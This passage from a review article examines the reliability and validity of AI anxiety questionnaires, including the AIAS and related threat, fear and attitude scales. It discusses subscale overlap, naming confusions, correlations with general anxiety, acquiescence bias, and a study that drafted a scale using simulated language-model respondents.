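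There is also direct evidence for keeping job replacement and sociotechnical blindness as separate subscales. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults with 63 items from several scales, including six on job replacement and four on sociotechnical blindness. Their factor analysis modeled only what the items share and let the factors correlate, which avoids both weaknesses of the 2019 method. In a random 70 percent of the sample, the two sets of items formed separate factors. The full nine-factor model then fit the data from the remaining 345 people well (CFI = 0.943, RMSEA = 0.045) and passed the Fornell–Larcker test. This is the best evidence for two subscales, but it isn't quite a test of the AIAS, because Uğur and Dursun reworded some items and credit 26 of them to Wang and Wang, whose scale has only 21. They also define sociotechnical blindness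 differently, as a sense that society is neglecting AI's risks.

On balance, the job replacement and sociotechnical blindness items cover different fears, but in Germany and Turkey the people who have one fear mostly have the other. Merging the two subscales would still lose information, since the Turkish teachers scored half a point higher on sociotechnical blindness than on job replacement. But the overlap makes it hard to separate their effects. If a researcher entered both subscales in a regression to find out which fear makes nurses avoid AI, a raw correlation of 0.86 would make the margin of error around each estimate about twice as wide as it would be if the subscales were unrelated. The researcher would need nearly four times as many nurses to make up for it. In a small sample, chance would largely determine which fear appeared to matter.

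Comparisons between one person's subscale scores have a similar limit. The random error in a score is its standard deviation times √(1 − alpha). Using Terzi's figures, that is 1.879 × √0.05 = 0.42 for job replacement and 1.805 × √0.11 = 0.60 for sociotechnical blindness, the subscale that covers misuse. The error in the difference is √(0.42² + 0.60²) = 0.73, so a gap has to exceed about 1.4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The bookkeeper rated job items 6, misuse items 5 and learning items 2. Her one-point gap between jobs and misuse could be due to chance, but her four-point gap between jobs and learning is far outside the corresponding margin of about 1.1. The subscales can therefore distinguish her from the colleague who dreads learning to use AI, but they can't show whether she is more worried about jobs or about misuse.

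### Consistency and the total score

Yıldırım, Gündüz and Şahin (2026), in *Reliability generalization of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, pooled the alphas from 15 studies that gave the 21-item scale to a total of 4,975 people. The pooled alpha for the total score was 0.949 (95 percent confidence interval 0.944 to 0.963). Alpha varied with country and field of study but was generally high. For 21 items, an alpha of 0.949 corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.47, so alpha is not high only because the scale is long.

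The same meta-analysis covers a 16-item Turkish version, for which ten studies of 3,407 people gave a pooled alpha of 0.878. The missing items explain little of the drop, because alpha would be 0.93 if the remaining 16 still correlated at 0.47. The translation, the response format or the people who took that version must account for most of it. An average can also hide unusual cases, such as the nursing students whose learning items barely correlated with one another. In the pilot for *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers*, alpha was 0.88 for all 21 items and 0.89 for the eight learning items alone. The full scale should have had the higher alpha because it is longer, so the four subscales must have been only weakly correlated in that sample.

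Internal consistency is now the best-documented property of the AIAS for ranking people on a subscale at one point in time. The total score is harder to defend. In Turkey, it correlates at 0.94 with the job replacement subscale but at only 0.68 with the learning subscale, although learning supplies eight of the 21 items. Researchers also compute the total differently. The usual sum gives learning the most weight, but Terzi's average total of 3.18 is the mean of the four subscale averages, so the three robot items count as much as the eight learning items. Averaging all 21 items would have given 2.98. Many studies nevertheless use only the total. *The Mediating Role of Work Engagement*, a study of nurses, reports an alpha of 0.97 and leaves the subscales to future research.

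Studies also use different versions of the AIAS. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a meta-analysis, accepted studies with either the 21-item or the 16-item version. *The Relationship Between Career Adaptability and Work Engagement Among Young Chinese Workers* measured AI anxiety with only five items, taken from the learning and job replacement subscales. Those items had a respectable alpha of 0.85, but a worker who feared only that governments would misuse AI could get the lowest possible score on them.

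## Do the other scales measure the same thing?

Many researchers measure AI anxiety without using the AIAS. *AI Anxiety and Its Related Factors* (Zhang, 2025) reviewed 13 studies of anxiety and other mental health problems linked to AI, and most used questions the researchers had written themselves. Other researchers have published scales whose names refer to anxiety, stress, fear, threat or attitude.

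A scale's name is a poor guide to what it measures. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) describes two common mistakes. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two scales measure the same thing because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that they measure different things because their names differ. Both mistakes are easy to make with AI scales, whose contents overlap a good deal, though not enough for a score on one to replace a score on another.

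### Other scales of anxiety

Li and Huang's questionnaire, presented in *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety based on the integrated fear acquisition theory* (2020), covers more topics than the AIAS. Using 494 valid responses, they confirmed eight factors: anxiety about privacy violations, biased behavior, job replacement, learning, existential risk, ethical violations, artificial consciousness and lack of transparency. They grouped these into four pairs, each representing a way people acquire a fear. One way is direct experience, as when an AI system discriminates against someone. Others involve indirect information or an innate unease about the unknown.

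The eight factors are useful because they cover privacy and bias, which the AIAS has no items on. The theory about how people acquire the fears needs other evidence, because a factor analysis can't show how people came to give their answers. A woman may fear biased AI because a hiring program once rejected her or because she read about someone else's rejection, and she could give the same answer in either case.

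*The AI Stress and Anxiety Scale (AISAS)* separates anxiety about AI from stress. Its developers wrote 62 draft items, refined them using expert ratings, and ran two preregistered studies, with plans published beforehand. Both samples were representative of UK adults. In the first study, with 301 adults, the items formed four factors: job concerns, AI-related stress, privacy concerns, and concerns about existential matters and machine consciousness. The second study tested this structure on 324 new people, a step Wang and Wang did not take in 2019, and supported it. Separating the factors was useful because privacy concerns were widespread but AI stress was infrequent, a difference that a single total would have hidden.

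### Threat and fear

The Threats of AI scale measures a judgement more than a feeling. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) gives the example of a person whose loan application an AI system will decide. He probably isn't afraid of the computer itself, but he considers how likely it is to harm him, for instance by refusing the loan. He becomes afraid if the threat seems serious and he sees no way to cope with it. On this theory, a perceived threat comes before fear and doesn't always lead to it.

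Each of the scale's 12 items has a gap that researchers fill in to suit their topic. For example, respondents rate how threatening they find AI applications that "recommend a medical treatment", from 1 ("non-threatening") to 5 ("very threatening"). Three items cover each of four functions: recognizing something, predicting how it will develop, recommending an action, and deciding on one. Recognizing combines perceiving and identifying, which were separate functions until 304 people in a pre-test failed to distinguish them.

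Kieslich and colleagues randomly assigned 891 members of a German online panel to questions about loans, hiring or medical treatment. The items on recognizing diseases averaged 1.9, while those on deciding on a treatment averaged 3.8. In hiring, the corresponding averages were 3.2 and 4.3. Because 82 percent of the sample had the highest school certificate, these figures don't describe Germany as a whole, but they show how much people's answers depend on what they imagine AI doing. If an item mentions only "artificial intelligence", two people with the same views may answer differently because one is thinking of X-rays and the other of a hiring program.

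The respondents also rated how afraid, frightened and anxious they felt. In the statistical model, a one-point increase in the perceived threat of any one function was associated with a 0.186-point increase in fear. Kieslich and colleagues call this a small effect, but someone who found all four functions one point more threatening would score about 0.74 points higher on fear (4 × 0.186), which is substantial on a five-point scale. The survey can't establish that the perceived threat causes the fear, because people who are already frightened may rate everything as more threatening.

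In the older Fear of Autonomous Robots and AI measure, people rate how afraid they are of four things: AI, robots that act on their own decisions, robots that replace workers, and people trusting AI to do work. Kieslich and colleagues object that this combines robots with AI, and a general fear with a specific economic one. Someone who fears only losing their job could get the same total as someone who fears only autonomous robots.

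### Fear inside attitude scales

Three of the five items in the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) form a subscale called fear. Respondents rate from 0 to 10 how much they agree that they fear AI, that AI will destroy humankind and that AI will cause many job losses. Only the first of these items describes a feeling, since the other two are predictions.

The developers tested the scale on 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the UK, most of them students. The item about fearing AI loaded above 0.80 on the fear factor in all three samples. The job item loaded at only 0.42, 0.23 and 0.29, so expecting job losses was only weakly related to the fear the items share. Suppose an accountant isn't afraid of AI and answers 1, doubts that it will destroy humankind and answers 3, but is certain that it will eliminate many jobs and answers 10. Her fear score is 4.7, about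 the same as the German sample's average of 4.6.

TU Chemnitz's *ATTARI*, a collection of attitude questionnaires, includes a 12-item scale with almost the same sentence, "I am afraid of AI." The answer counts toward an overall attitude score, so agreement is interpreted as a less favourable attitude, whereas on the other questionnaire it is interpreted as more fear.

The 20-item General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS) scores positive and negative attitudes separately. Schepman and Rodway (2023) carried out a confirmatory validation of it. One negative item reads "I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence." Krägeloh (2025) objects that such an item may express anxiety more than an attitude. The item comes close to the psychiatric definition of anxiety because it combines a bodily reaction with a future threat. Most AIAS items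 don't mention a bodily reaction.

Krägeloh set out to measure attitudes separately from anxiety. The starting point was 96 items, 44 of them reworded from two robot questionnaires, and the respondents were 604 US adults. To choose among the items, Krägeloh used Rasch analysis, which assumes that the answer to an item depends only on the gap between the person's level of the attitude (θ) and how hard the item is to agree with (b). For items with two possible answers, the probability of agreeing is:

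P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If the person's level equals the item's difficulty, the probability is 0.50. If the person's level is one unit higher, the probability is 0.73. Krägeloh used a version of the model extended to items with five possible answers, and removed items that didn't fit. One positive item was removed because adults under 36 agreed with it more than adults over 57 who had the same overall attitude.

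When Krägeloh tried to build a single scale from positive and reversed negative items, every negative item eventually dropped out. Separate analyses of the two sets then produced the Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory, with eight positive and eight negative items. The negative half fit the model only after Krägeloh combined six of its items into one unit because they began with similar wording. This correction is standard, but it left only three units to check for misfit.

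The six items in the negative half of this attitude inventory all begin with "I am concerned", "I am afraid" or "I am worried". That half looks a lot like much of the AIAS, the best-known anxiety scale, which has ten items that begin with "I am afraid". A researcher who relied on the names of the two scales would probably expect them to differ more.

Positive attitudes are easier to distinguish from fear. Grassini, in *Development and validation of the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4)*, started with four items about AI's benefits and the respondent's plans to use it, plus a fifth stating that AI is a threat to humans. Among 230 UK adults, the reversed threat item correlated at only 0.15 to 0.34 with the others. Grassini dropped it, suggested it might measure fear, and confirmed that the remaining four items formed a single factor among 300 US adults. In Krägeloh's data, the positive and negative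 halves correlated at −0.29.

Both results suggest that how much people like AI only weakly predicts how much they worry about it. A nurse may like a program that writes up her notes and still dread what similar programs could do in a war. The negative relationship between liking and fearing AI is probably somewhat stronger than these figures suggest, though, because people who tend to agree with every statement score high on both liking and fear.

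The table compares the main scales. For the ATAI, the GAAIS and Krägeloh's inventory, it covers only the fear or negative items.

| Scale | Intended construct | Items | People tested | Coverage of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAS | AI anxiety | 21, on learning, jobs and dependence, misuse and control, and human-like robots | 301 in Taiwan | AI that gets out of control |
| Li and Huang's questionnaire | AI anxiety | Eight topics, including privacy, bias and transparency | 494 | Existential risk and artificial consciousness |
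| Threats of AI scale | Perceived threat | 12, on four functions of AI | 891 in Germany | None as tested |
| ATAI, fear items | Fear | 3, on fear, jobs and the destruction of humankind | 461 in Germany, 413 in China, 84 in the UK | Destruction of humankind |
| GAAIS, negative half | Negative attitude | 8, on dangers, misuse and discomfort | UK adults | AI taking control of people |
| AISAS | AI anxiety and stress | Four topics, including jobs and privacy | 301 and 324 in the UK | Existential and consciousness concerns |
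| AI Attitudes Inventory, negative half | Negative attitude | 8, on social harm, privacy and misuse | 604 in the US | Harm to humanity and AI as living beings |
| AIAS-4 | Favourable attitude | 4, on benefits and future use | 230 in the UK, 300 in the US | None |

### Confusions of name

High scores on the AIAS and on Grassini's AIAS-4 have roughly opposite meanings, although the abbreviation makes the AIAS-4 look like a short version of the AIAS. A high AIAS score means that a person is anxious about AI, while a high AIAS-4 score means that she likes it. Someone who searched for studies by abbreviation could average the two by mistake. Krägeloh's discussion adds to the confusion by listing the discarded threat item among Grassini's final four.

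Another scale has the same name and abbreviation as Wang and Wang's. Alshaibani, Al-Rahmi and Tawafak developed it with 219 faculty members and graduate students at Taif University in Saudi Arabia (*Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, 2025). It covers anxieties about using AI in academic writing: inaccurate output, accidental plagiarism, missing university guidelines and the loss of research skills. A lecturer whose university has no policy on chatbots could score high on the guidelines items without worrying about AI outside her own articles.

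Dramatic labels can also mislead. *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* (2025) describes "annihilation anxiety" as one of two dimensions of AI anxiety. The definition refers to existential concerns about human identity and autonomy, although the phrase suggests fear of extinction. A novelist who feels that AI makes her work meaningless could have this anxiety without fearing that anyone will die.

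Misnamed AIAS subscales cause similar confusion. *Artificial intelligence anxiety, digital well-being, and future career concerns*, a study of 820 students in Jordan, defines "performance anxiety" as concern that AI will outperform people, but the subscale measures anxiety about learning to use AI. The difference affects what a university should do, because a gentler introductory course might help students who are anxious about learning to use AI but wouldn't change the prospects of those who expect AI to outperform them.

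Lemay and colleagues refer to "socio-technical illiteracy" where Wang and Wang have "sociotechnical blindness", which makes an already poor name worse.

The term "AI anxiety" can refer to a broad construct or to one part of it. In the AIAS, fear of losing jobs is part of AI anxiety. Uğur and Dursun adapted 16 items from Wang and Wang to measure "AI anxiety" as general unease, and treated job replacement as a separate dimension, so they could test whether job fears predict AI anxiety. With the AIAS total, the same test would be partly circular, because the total includes the job items.

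Literature reviews further blur the distinctions between the scales. Grassini describes the Threats of AI scale as a measure of fear, although Kieslich and colleagues write that they focus on threats, not fear. Stein (2024) lists both that scale and the AIAS as measures of attitudes.

### How closely two scales agree

Researchers could resolve much of this confusion by giving the same people two scales, but few developers have done so. The AISAS developers compared their scale with established measures of anxiety, stress and readiness for technology, among others. Krägeloh did not compare the new inventory with any other scale of attitudes toward AI.

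Mukherjee, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of the Scale for Artificial Intelligence Anxiety*, did make a direct comparison. They gave their own 20-item scale to 881 Indian adults along with the AIAS, and the two totals correlated at 0.772. The scales therefore share about 60 percent of their variance. Correcting for random error, with an alpha of 0.922 for the new scale and 0.964 for the AIAS, gives a higher figure:

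0.772 / √(0.922 × 0.964) = about 0.82

This is good convergent evidence. The two scales would put people in a broadly similar order, but they are not interchangeable. Two subscales of the AIAS, job replacement and sociotechnical blindness, were more closely related to each other in the German survey than the two scales are. Differences in content help to explain the gap. Eight AIAS items are about learning to use AI, while the Indian scale includes surveillance, fake videos, terrorism and weapons. The answer options also differ, as Indian respondents indicated how often a statement applied to them, from "never" to "always", whereas AIAS respondents rate their agreement.

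The correlation of 0.772 may also be too high, because people answered both questionnaires on the same occasion and neither has any reversed items.

In the Indian scale, an item about AI replacing the human workforce has a loading of −0.80 on the first factor, while an item about job insecurity because of AI has a loading of +0.80. These worries are too similar to be opposites, so the published loadings probably contain an error. Mukherjee and colleagues also report a "construct validity" of 0.544, but this figure is only the share of variance that the two factors explain and doesn't show what the factors measure.

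### Control, consciousness and extinction

Most of the scales include at least one item about advanced AI. The Indian scale has an item about "AI becoming powerful enough to control the world and humans", and Uğur and Dursun used three items on "cybernetic revolt", the fear of AI systems that act autonomously or dominate people. The ATAI has the bluntest item, "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind." The Threats of AI scale had no such item when Kieslich and colleagues tested it, but another researcher could fill the gaps in its items with an action such as launching a weapon.

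A single item has little influence on the total score. On the Indian scale, someone who changes her answer on AI controlling the world from "never" to "always" gains four points, which is only about a quarter of the standard deviation of 15.4 points.

Some items are also worded so that a person's answer may not reflect how anxious they are. A researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 15 percent may be very worried about it, but she should disagree that AI "will destroy humankind". Conversely, a person can agree with the item "Something bad might happen if AI developed into living beings" in Krägeloh's inventory while considering that development impossible. Krägeloh had removed two items that linked overdependence on AI to "something bad might happen", reasoning that hardly anyone could disagree with them. The same objection seems to apply to the item about living beings.

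A separate subscale is more informative because researchers can report its score on its own, as they can with the AISAS and Li and Huang's questionnaire. However, the AISAS combines existential concerns with concerns about consciousness. One person might worry that an AI system could escape human control even without being conscious, while another might worry mainly that a conscious AI could suffer. The combined score could not distinguish these two people.

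### A scale drafted with simulated respondents

Testing draft items on hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so Cipriani and colleagues tested whether a language model could replace people in the early stages. In one of their four studies, they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, to draft a new AI anxiety scale. They told the model to answer 30 draft items as a UK resident of a given age, gender and ethnicity. They did this for 300 simulated people, with three versions of the instructions, and averaged the answers. An exploratory factor analysis of the results produced 13 items in five subscales: competence, jobs, stress from adapting to AI, privacy and machine consciousness.

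In March 2025, Cipriani and colleagues gave the items to 301 real UK adults. The five-factor model had a CFI of 0.943 and a TLI of 0.920, which are acceptable by the looser convention. But the RMSEA (0.088) and SRMR (0.086) both exceeded the limit of 0.080 they had set. They still counted the structure as supported, though it would be fairer to say it was roughly reproduced.

Real people who scored higher on the competence concerns subscale scored lower on stress from adapting to AI (r = −0.33), though people who worry about their ability to use AI should report more stress. Perhaps the items express confidence, so that a high score means less worry. The AISAS covers the other four topics but not competence. Its first study also had 301 UK adults, so the scale may be a later version of this prototype.

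The simulated and real answers were alike in some ways. The items were related to their factors with similar strength in both groups, and simulated and real respondents with the same underlying level of concern gave similar average answers. This is not very surprising, because language models learn from text which statements tend to go together. Simulated data is therefore useful for finding items that are confusing or belong with a different group of items before anyone pays for a survey.

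Average scores for the simulated and real people differed on every subscale except jobs, and the spread and shape of the scores differed on all five. Age may explain part of this, since the simulated people averaged 53 years old and the real people 46. Cipriani and colleagues point out a more basic problem: 300 answers from one model are repeated draws from a single system, and the random variation between them is not the variation between 300 people with different lives. A government therefore couldn't use such answers to estimate how many of its citizens fear conscious machines.

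A newer model might reproduce the scores more closely, but researchers would still need answers from real people to check. A model that works for one scale may also fail on a different one. In another of the four studies, simulated answers to a questionnaire on noticing climate change fit its known structure poorly, with a CFI of 0.827.

### Scales for healthcare

The 2026 COSMIN review by Hu and colleagues gives an idea of how well researchers test scales in a related field, attitudes toward AI in healthcare. Of the 17 questionnaires, nine received an A, which means reviewers can recommend them, six received a B, and two received a C. The AAAW, a scale of attitudes toward AI at work, had the best overall results.

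The nine A grades seem generous given the gaps the review found in the evidence, largely because a scale can earn an A with favorable but weak evidence on its content and some evidence of internal consistency. It doesn't need evidence that it predicts behavior or works in a second country. Reviewers also grade each scale separately, so a hospital that switched from one A-rated scale to another could not assume that the same nurses would score as the most worried.

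## Are the scores separate from general anxiety and from dislike of AI?

A nurse can get a high score on an AI anxiety scale because AI worries her, because most things worry her, or because she dislikes AI without being afraid of it. Researchers can check for the last two explanations by correlating AI anxiety scores with measures of general anxiety, other fears and attitudes toward AI. No theory predicts exact values, but if the score is valid, the correlations should follow a rough order of size.

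An AI anxiety scale should correlate most highly with another AI anxiety scale. The next highest correlation should be with negative attitudes toward AI, because people tend to dislike what frightens them, although plenty of people dislike AI for other reasons. The correlation should be lower with fear of a related technology, such as drones, and lower still with an unrelated fear, such as fear of loneliness. Scores should also rise modestly with anxiety symptoms, trait anxiety (a lasting tendency to feel anxious) and neuroticism (a lasting tendency toward negative emotions), since anxious people worry more about most things. Correlations of zero with all three would suggest that the answers have little to do with anxiety, while correlations of 0.80 would suggest that they mostly reflect general anxiety and have little to do with AI.

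### Anxiety symptoms and temperament

The best figures on symptoms come from Germany. Hajek and colleagues gave their 3,270 respondents the GAD-7, a seven-item questionnaire on anxiety symptoms, and the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire on depressive symptoms. The AIAS total correlated at 0.34 with anxiety symptoms and at 0.32 with depressive symptoms. Alpha was 0.97 for the AIAS and 0.92 for the GAD-7, so correcting the first figure for random error changes it very little:

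0.34 / √(0.97 × 0.92) = about 0.36

Scores for AI anxiety on the AIAS and for anxiety symptoms on the GAD-7 share about 13 percent of their variance. For someone whose GAD-7 score is one standard deviation above average, the best guess is an AIAS score 11 points above the average of 69.6. That guess is typically off by about 31 points, so the GAD-7 is nearly useless for predicting how anxious a particular person is about AI.

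In the same survey, the overlapping measures of anxiety symptoms and depressive symptoms correlated at 0.81, or 0.89 after correction. AI anxiety correlated far less strongly with either of them.

It is odd, though, that AI anxiety was almost as closely related to depressive symptoms as to anxiety symptoms. If it is a specific form of anxiety, the link with anxiety should be clearly stronger. A partial correlation estimates how much of that link remains among people with the same level of depressive symptoms:

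(0.34 − 0.32 × 0.81) / √[(1 − 0.32²) × (1 − 0.81²)] = about 0.15

So most of the link seems to involve general distress rather than anxiety specifically. *Affective neuroscience theory and attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (2024) offers some support for this, since it found that people prone to sadness in particular reported more fear of AI on the ATAI.

Hajek and colleagues compare their correlation of 0.34 with those that other studies found between general anxiety symptoms and specific anxieties: 0.31 for climate anxiety, 0.64 for fear of war and 0.76 for anxiety about the coronavirus pandemic. The figure for AI anxiety is closest to the one for climate anxiety, which is also about a slow and partly distant problem. The comparison is loose because the studies used different questionnaires and samples. A high correlation also doesn't prove that a scale is bad. In a pandemic, the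 virus may be the main reason people can't relax, so even a perfect measure of pandemic anxiety would correlate strongly with general symptoms. If AI disrupted people's lives as much, a good AI anxiety scale might also correlate strongly with those symptoms.

There is less evidence on temperament. Stănescu (2026), in *Neuroticism and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety*, found that people higher in neuroticism reported more AI anxiety. Illusory beliefs strongly mediated this link, meaning that they statistically accounted for part of it. A mediation analysis can't by itself show whether the beliefs or the anxiety came first, and people already anxious about AI may accept such beliefs more readily. Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, recount repeated findings that people higher in neuroticism view AI more negatively.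 More agreeable people viewed AI more positively in several studies but more negatively in a Turkish sample.

### One correlation, two readings

Researchers disagree about what a correlation with general anxiety means for a scale's validity. In *Validity and reliability of the Chinese version of Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave 1,483 people in China a translation of the Threats of AI scale and a 20-item questionnaire on general anxiety. Perceived threat correlated with general anxiety at 0.19 for AI in lending, 0.17 for hiring and 0.14 for medicine. Cai and colleagues call these correlations high and count them as evidence of criterion validity because, they argue, people who feel threatened become anxious.

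The correlations are low. The largest corresponds to less than 4 percent shared variance, and in a sample of that size any correlation above about 0.05 is statistically significant. A correlation of 0.70 for lending would have been a reason to distrust the scale as a measure of threat from AI, because it would have meant that people's answers about loan software depended heavily on how anxious they were in general. By the reasoning of Cai and colleagues, however, it would have been even better evidence for the scale.

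The low values support the scale if we read them as discriminant evidence, but they add little support for its criterion validity. The natural criterion for a perceived threat from AI in lending is fear of AI in lending, not general anxiety. Someone who thinks loan software is a serious threat may still feel little anxiety because she already owns her house.

Hajek and colleagues measured anxiety symptoms because they expected AI anxiety, as a form of anxiety, to be related to them. They then treat the moderate size of the correlation as plausible because AI anxiety is also a construct of its own. The two arguments are compatible, but together they mean that few results would have counted against the scale. The researchers predicted only that AI anxiety would be more closely related to symptoms than to life satisfaction or *ikigai*, a Japanese concept of purpose in life. The results fit this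 prediction, since the correlations with life satisfaction and *ikigai* were only −0.16 and −0.21, but a correlation of 0.80 with anxiety symptoms would have fit it too. Researchers could make the test stricter by naming an acceptable range for the correlation with symptoms, say 0.20 to 0.50, before they collect the data.

The right range for a correlation also depends on how AI anxiety is defined. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* defines the condition as a state of fear, anxiety and stress that arises from too little understanding of AI or control over it. A very strong correlation with AI-related stress would support a scale based on that definition but would be a problem for the AISAS, which scores anxiety and stress separately.

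### Other fears

In the 2015 Chapman Survey of American Fears, a nationally representative random sample of 1,541 US adults reported how afraid they were of many things. Four of the questions make up the Fear of Autonomous Robots and AI measure. Scores on this measure correlated at 0.36 with fear of drones, 0.25 with fear of loneliness and 0.23 with fear of becoming unemployed. The developers concluded that fear of robots and AI is related to the other fears but distinct from them.

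The correlations with age support that conclusion. Older people were less afraid of unemployment (r = −0.33) and, less so, of loneliness (−0.13), but very slightly more afraid of robots and AI (0.05). These differences would be hard to explain if the four questions measured only how fearful a person is in general.

The correlation with fear of unemployment fits the expected order less well. One of the four questions is about robots replacing workers, so the measure should be more closely related to fear of unemployment than to fear of loneliness, but the two correlations are nearly the same. Some respondents probably feared for other people's jobs rather than their own. A general tendency to be afraid may also have produced most of both correlations.

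These correlations are probably all underestimates, because the survey measured each of the other fears with a single question, and answers to single questions contain a lot of random error. If each question had a reliability of 0.60, which is only a guess, the correlation with fear of drones would rise from 0.36 to about 0.48, and the correlation with fear of loneliness from 0.25 to about 0.33. The measure would still look separate from both fears.

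The sociologist Paul McClure analyzed the same survey. Baylor University's *People Afraid of Robots Are Much More Likely to Fear Losing Their Jobs* (2017) reports that the people he classified as technophobes were much more likely to have anxiety-related mental health problems. McClure nevertheless said they were "not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people". As support, the university reports that they feared automation more than romantic rejection, public speaking or police brutality. That ranking doesn't rule out general fearfulness, because someone who fears nearly everything can still fear automation most. A better test would compare people with the same overall level of fear and see whether fear of technology still predicted anything about them.

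### Dislike of AI

AI anxiety is much harder to separate from dislike of AI than from anxiety symptoms. Juranek and Pochwatko gave 332 Polish adults the AIAS and the ATTARI-12, a 12-item attitude scale. The two scores correlated at −0.69, so they share almost half their variance. *Insights into the relationship between anxiety and attitudes toward artificial intelligence among nursing students* reports a similar correlation, 0.66, between AI anxiety and negative attitudes. That study is weak evidence, though, because it reports an average of 25.7 on a subscale with a maximum of 25.

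Some of the overlap arises because one ATTARI-12 item is about being afraid of AI. The scale has four items each on what people feel about AI, what they think of it and how they behave toward it. AI anxiety was most closely related to the items on feelings (−0.69), followed by behavior (−0.64) and thoughts (−0.56). This is the order expected of a measure of anxiety, although the differences are small.

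The table lists the correlations of the AIAS total with other measures, from strongest to weakest. The correlation with another AI anxiety scale comes from the Indian study by Mukherjee, Roy and colleagues.

| Other measure | Correlation with AIAS total | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitude toward interacting with robots | 0.80 | Juranek and Pochwatko |
| Another AI anxiety scale | 0.77 | Mukherjee and colleagues |
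| Attitude toward AI (ATTARI-12) | −0.69 | Juranek and Pochwatko |
| Negative attitude toward robots with human traits | 0.58 | Juranek and Pochwatko |
| Favorable attitude toward AI (AIAS-4) | −0.55 | Juranek and Pochwatko |
| Belief that human nature is unique | 0.38 | Juranek and Pochwatko |
| Anxiety symptoms | 0.34 | Hajek and colleagues |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.32 | Hajek and colleagues |
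| Purpose in life (*ikigai*) | −0.21 | Hajek and colleagues |
| Life satisfaction | −0.16 | Hajek and colleagues |

Most of the order is as expected, but the first row is surprising. The AIAS correlated at least as strongly with a questionnaire about robots in Poland as it did with another AI anxiety scale in India. The three AIAS items on human-like robots can't fully explain this, because the learning subscale doesn't mention robots and still correlated at 0.73 with the robot attitude, compared with 0.60 for the subscale on misuse and loss of control. Perhaps people who are nervous about handling one kind of unfamiliar machine are also nervous about handling others.

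Lemay and colleagues similarly found that general reluctance about technology was related to all four AIAS subscales among their 65 students, with medium-sized effects. The sample is tiny, but the result is another sign that part of the AIAS score reflects feelings about technology as a whole.

The Polish figures need some caution too. Juranek and Pochwatko started with 494 people and excluded about a third, mostly because they failed a question that told them which answer to choose. On one recruitment platform, 42 percent failed it. People answered more than 50 items in less than seven minutes on average, so some of those who passed were probably not reading carefully either.

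If AI anxiety scores share half their variance with attitudes toward AI, the other half could still contain something useful, such as the difference between people who calmly dislike AI and people who lose sleep over it. Researchers would have to show that the anxiety scores predict lost sleep or avoidance among people with the same attitude toward AI.

### The habit of agreeing

All 21 AIAS items are worded in the same direction, so a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content always raises the score. A person who marks each answer one point higher than she feels gains 21 points, nearly two-thirds of a standard deviation in the German sample. If half the items were reversed, so that agreement meant less anxiety, her extra points on one half would cancel those on the other.

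The habit can also create a correlation between two scales that have nothing else in common. If it accounts for 20 percent of the variance in each scale's scores, the scores will correlate at 0.20.

A habit of agreeing with survey statements may explain some strange results in the Turkish survey by Uğur and Dursun. Confidence with technology correlated at 0.46 with technoparanoia, a fear of surveillance and misuse. People who agreed that they were confident in using technology to solve problems therefore also tended to agree that someone is secretly using AI to monitor society. General AI anxiety correlated at 0.61 with willingness to learn about AI, as strongly as with any of the fears. Well-informed people may be both more interested and more worried, but the survey can't distinguish this explanation from a habit of agreeing.

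The Polish correlations are also consistent with a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content. The AIAS correlated at −0.69 with the ATTARI-12, which has six positive and six negative items, so the habit should mostly cancel out in the ATTARI-12 score. The correlation with the AIAS-4 was weaker, at −0.55. The AIAS-4 has only positive items, so habitual agreement raises both scores and hides part of the negative relationship. The correlation with the robot questionnaire was 0.80. Agreeing with its statements about being nervous around robots raises the score, so the habit adds to the positive relationship. The scales also differ in content, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

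Researchers can estimate the effect of wording with a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor shared by all the items and on one or more narrower factors. The narrower factors are uncorrelated with the general one, and one of them can represent wording. Juranek and Pochwatko used this method on the ATTARI-12, as its original developers had. A model with only a general attitude factor fit badly (CFI = 0.839, RMSEA = 0.163). Adding a factor for the negatively worded items improved the fit (0.916 and 0.125) more than adding factors for feelings and thoughts did (0.876 and 0.155). Only a model with wording and all three parts of attitude fit well (0.994 and 0.040). Wording therefore affected answers to the attitude scale at least as much as the distinction between feelings and thoughts did. Juranek and Pochwatko reached the final model after testing several on one small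 sample, so its fit may not hold up in new data.

Hajek and colleagues did not report a bifactor model for the AIAS. Such a model would show how much of the job replacement score, for example, is specific to jobs and how much reflects what all 21 items share. It could not show what the items share. Agreeing with any item raises the anxiety score, so the general factor would combine anxiety about AI with a habit of agreeing.

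Separating anxiety about AI from a habit of agreeing with items would require reversed items. These are hard to write because Krägeloh's results suggest that liking AI is not simply the opposite of worrying about it. A reversed item for the AIAS would have to deny the fear without praising the technology, as in "I feel calm when I think about how people might misuse AI." Someone who agrees with both that item and one that expresses fear of misuse is probably agreeing out of habit or not reading.

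### Anxiety and the use of AI

Uğur and Dursun found that people who use AI scored higher on AI anxiety than people who don't. The reverse would be expected if AI anxiety keeps people away from AI, as Wang and Wang's definition implies. On a five-point scale, the 558 users in the survey averaged 3.82 for general AI anxiety, against 3.60 for the 593 non-users. Users also scored higher on technoparanoia (3.50 against 3.29) and on sociotechnical blindness (3.50 against 3.32), which Uğur and Dursun define as a sense that society is neglecting AI's risks. The differences are small, at most 0.29 of a standard deviation. A difference in job replacement anxiety was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

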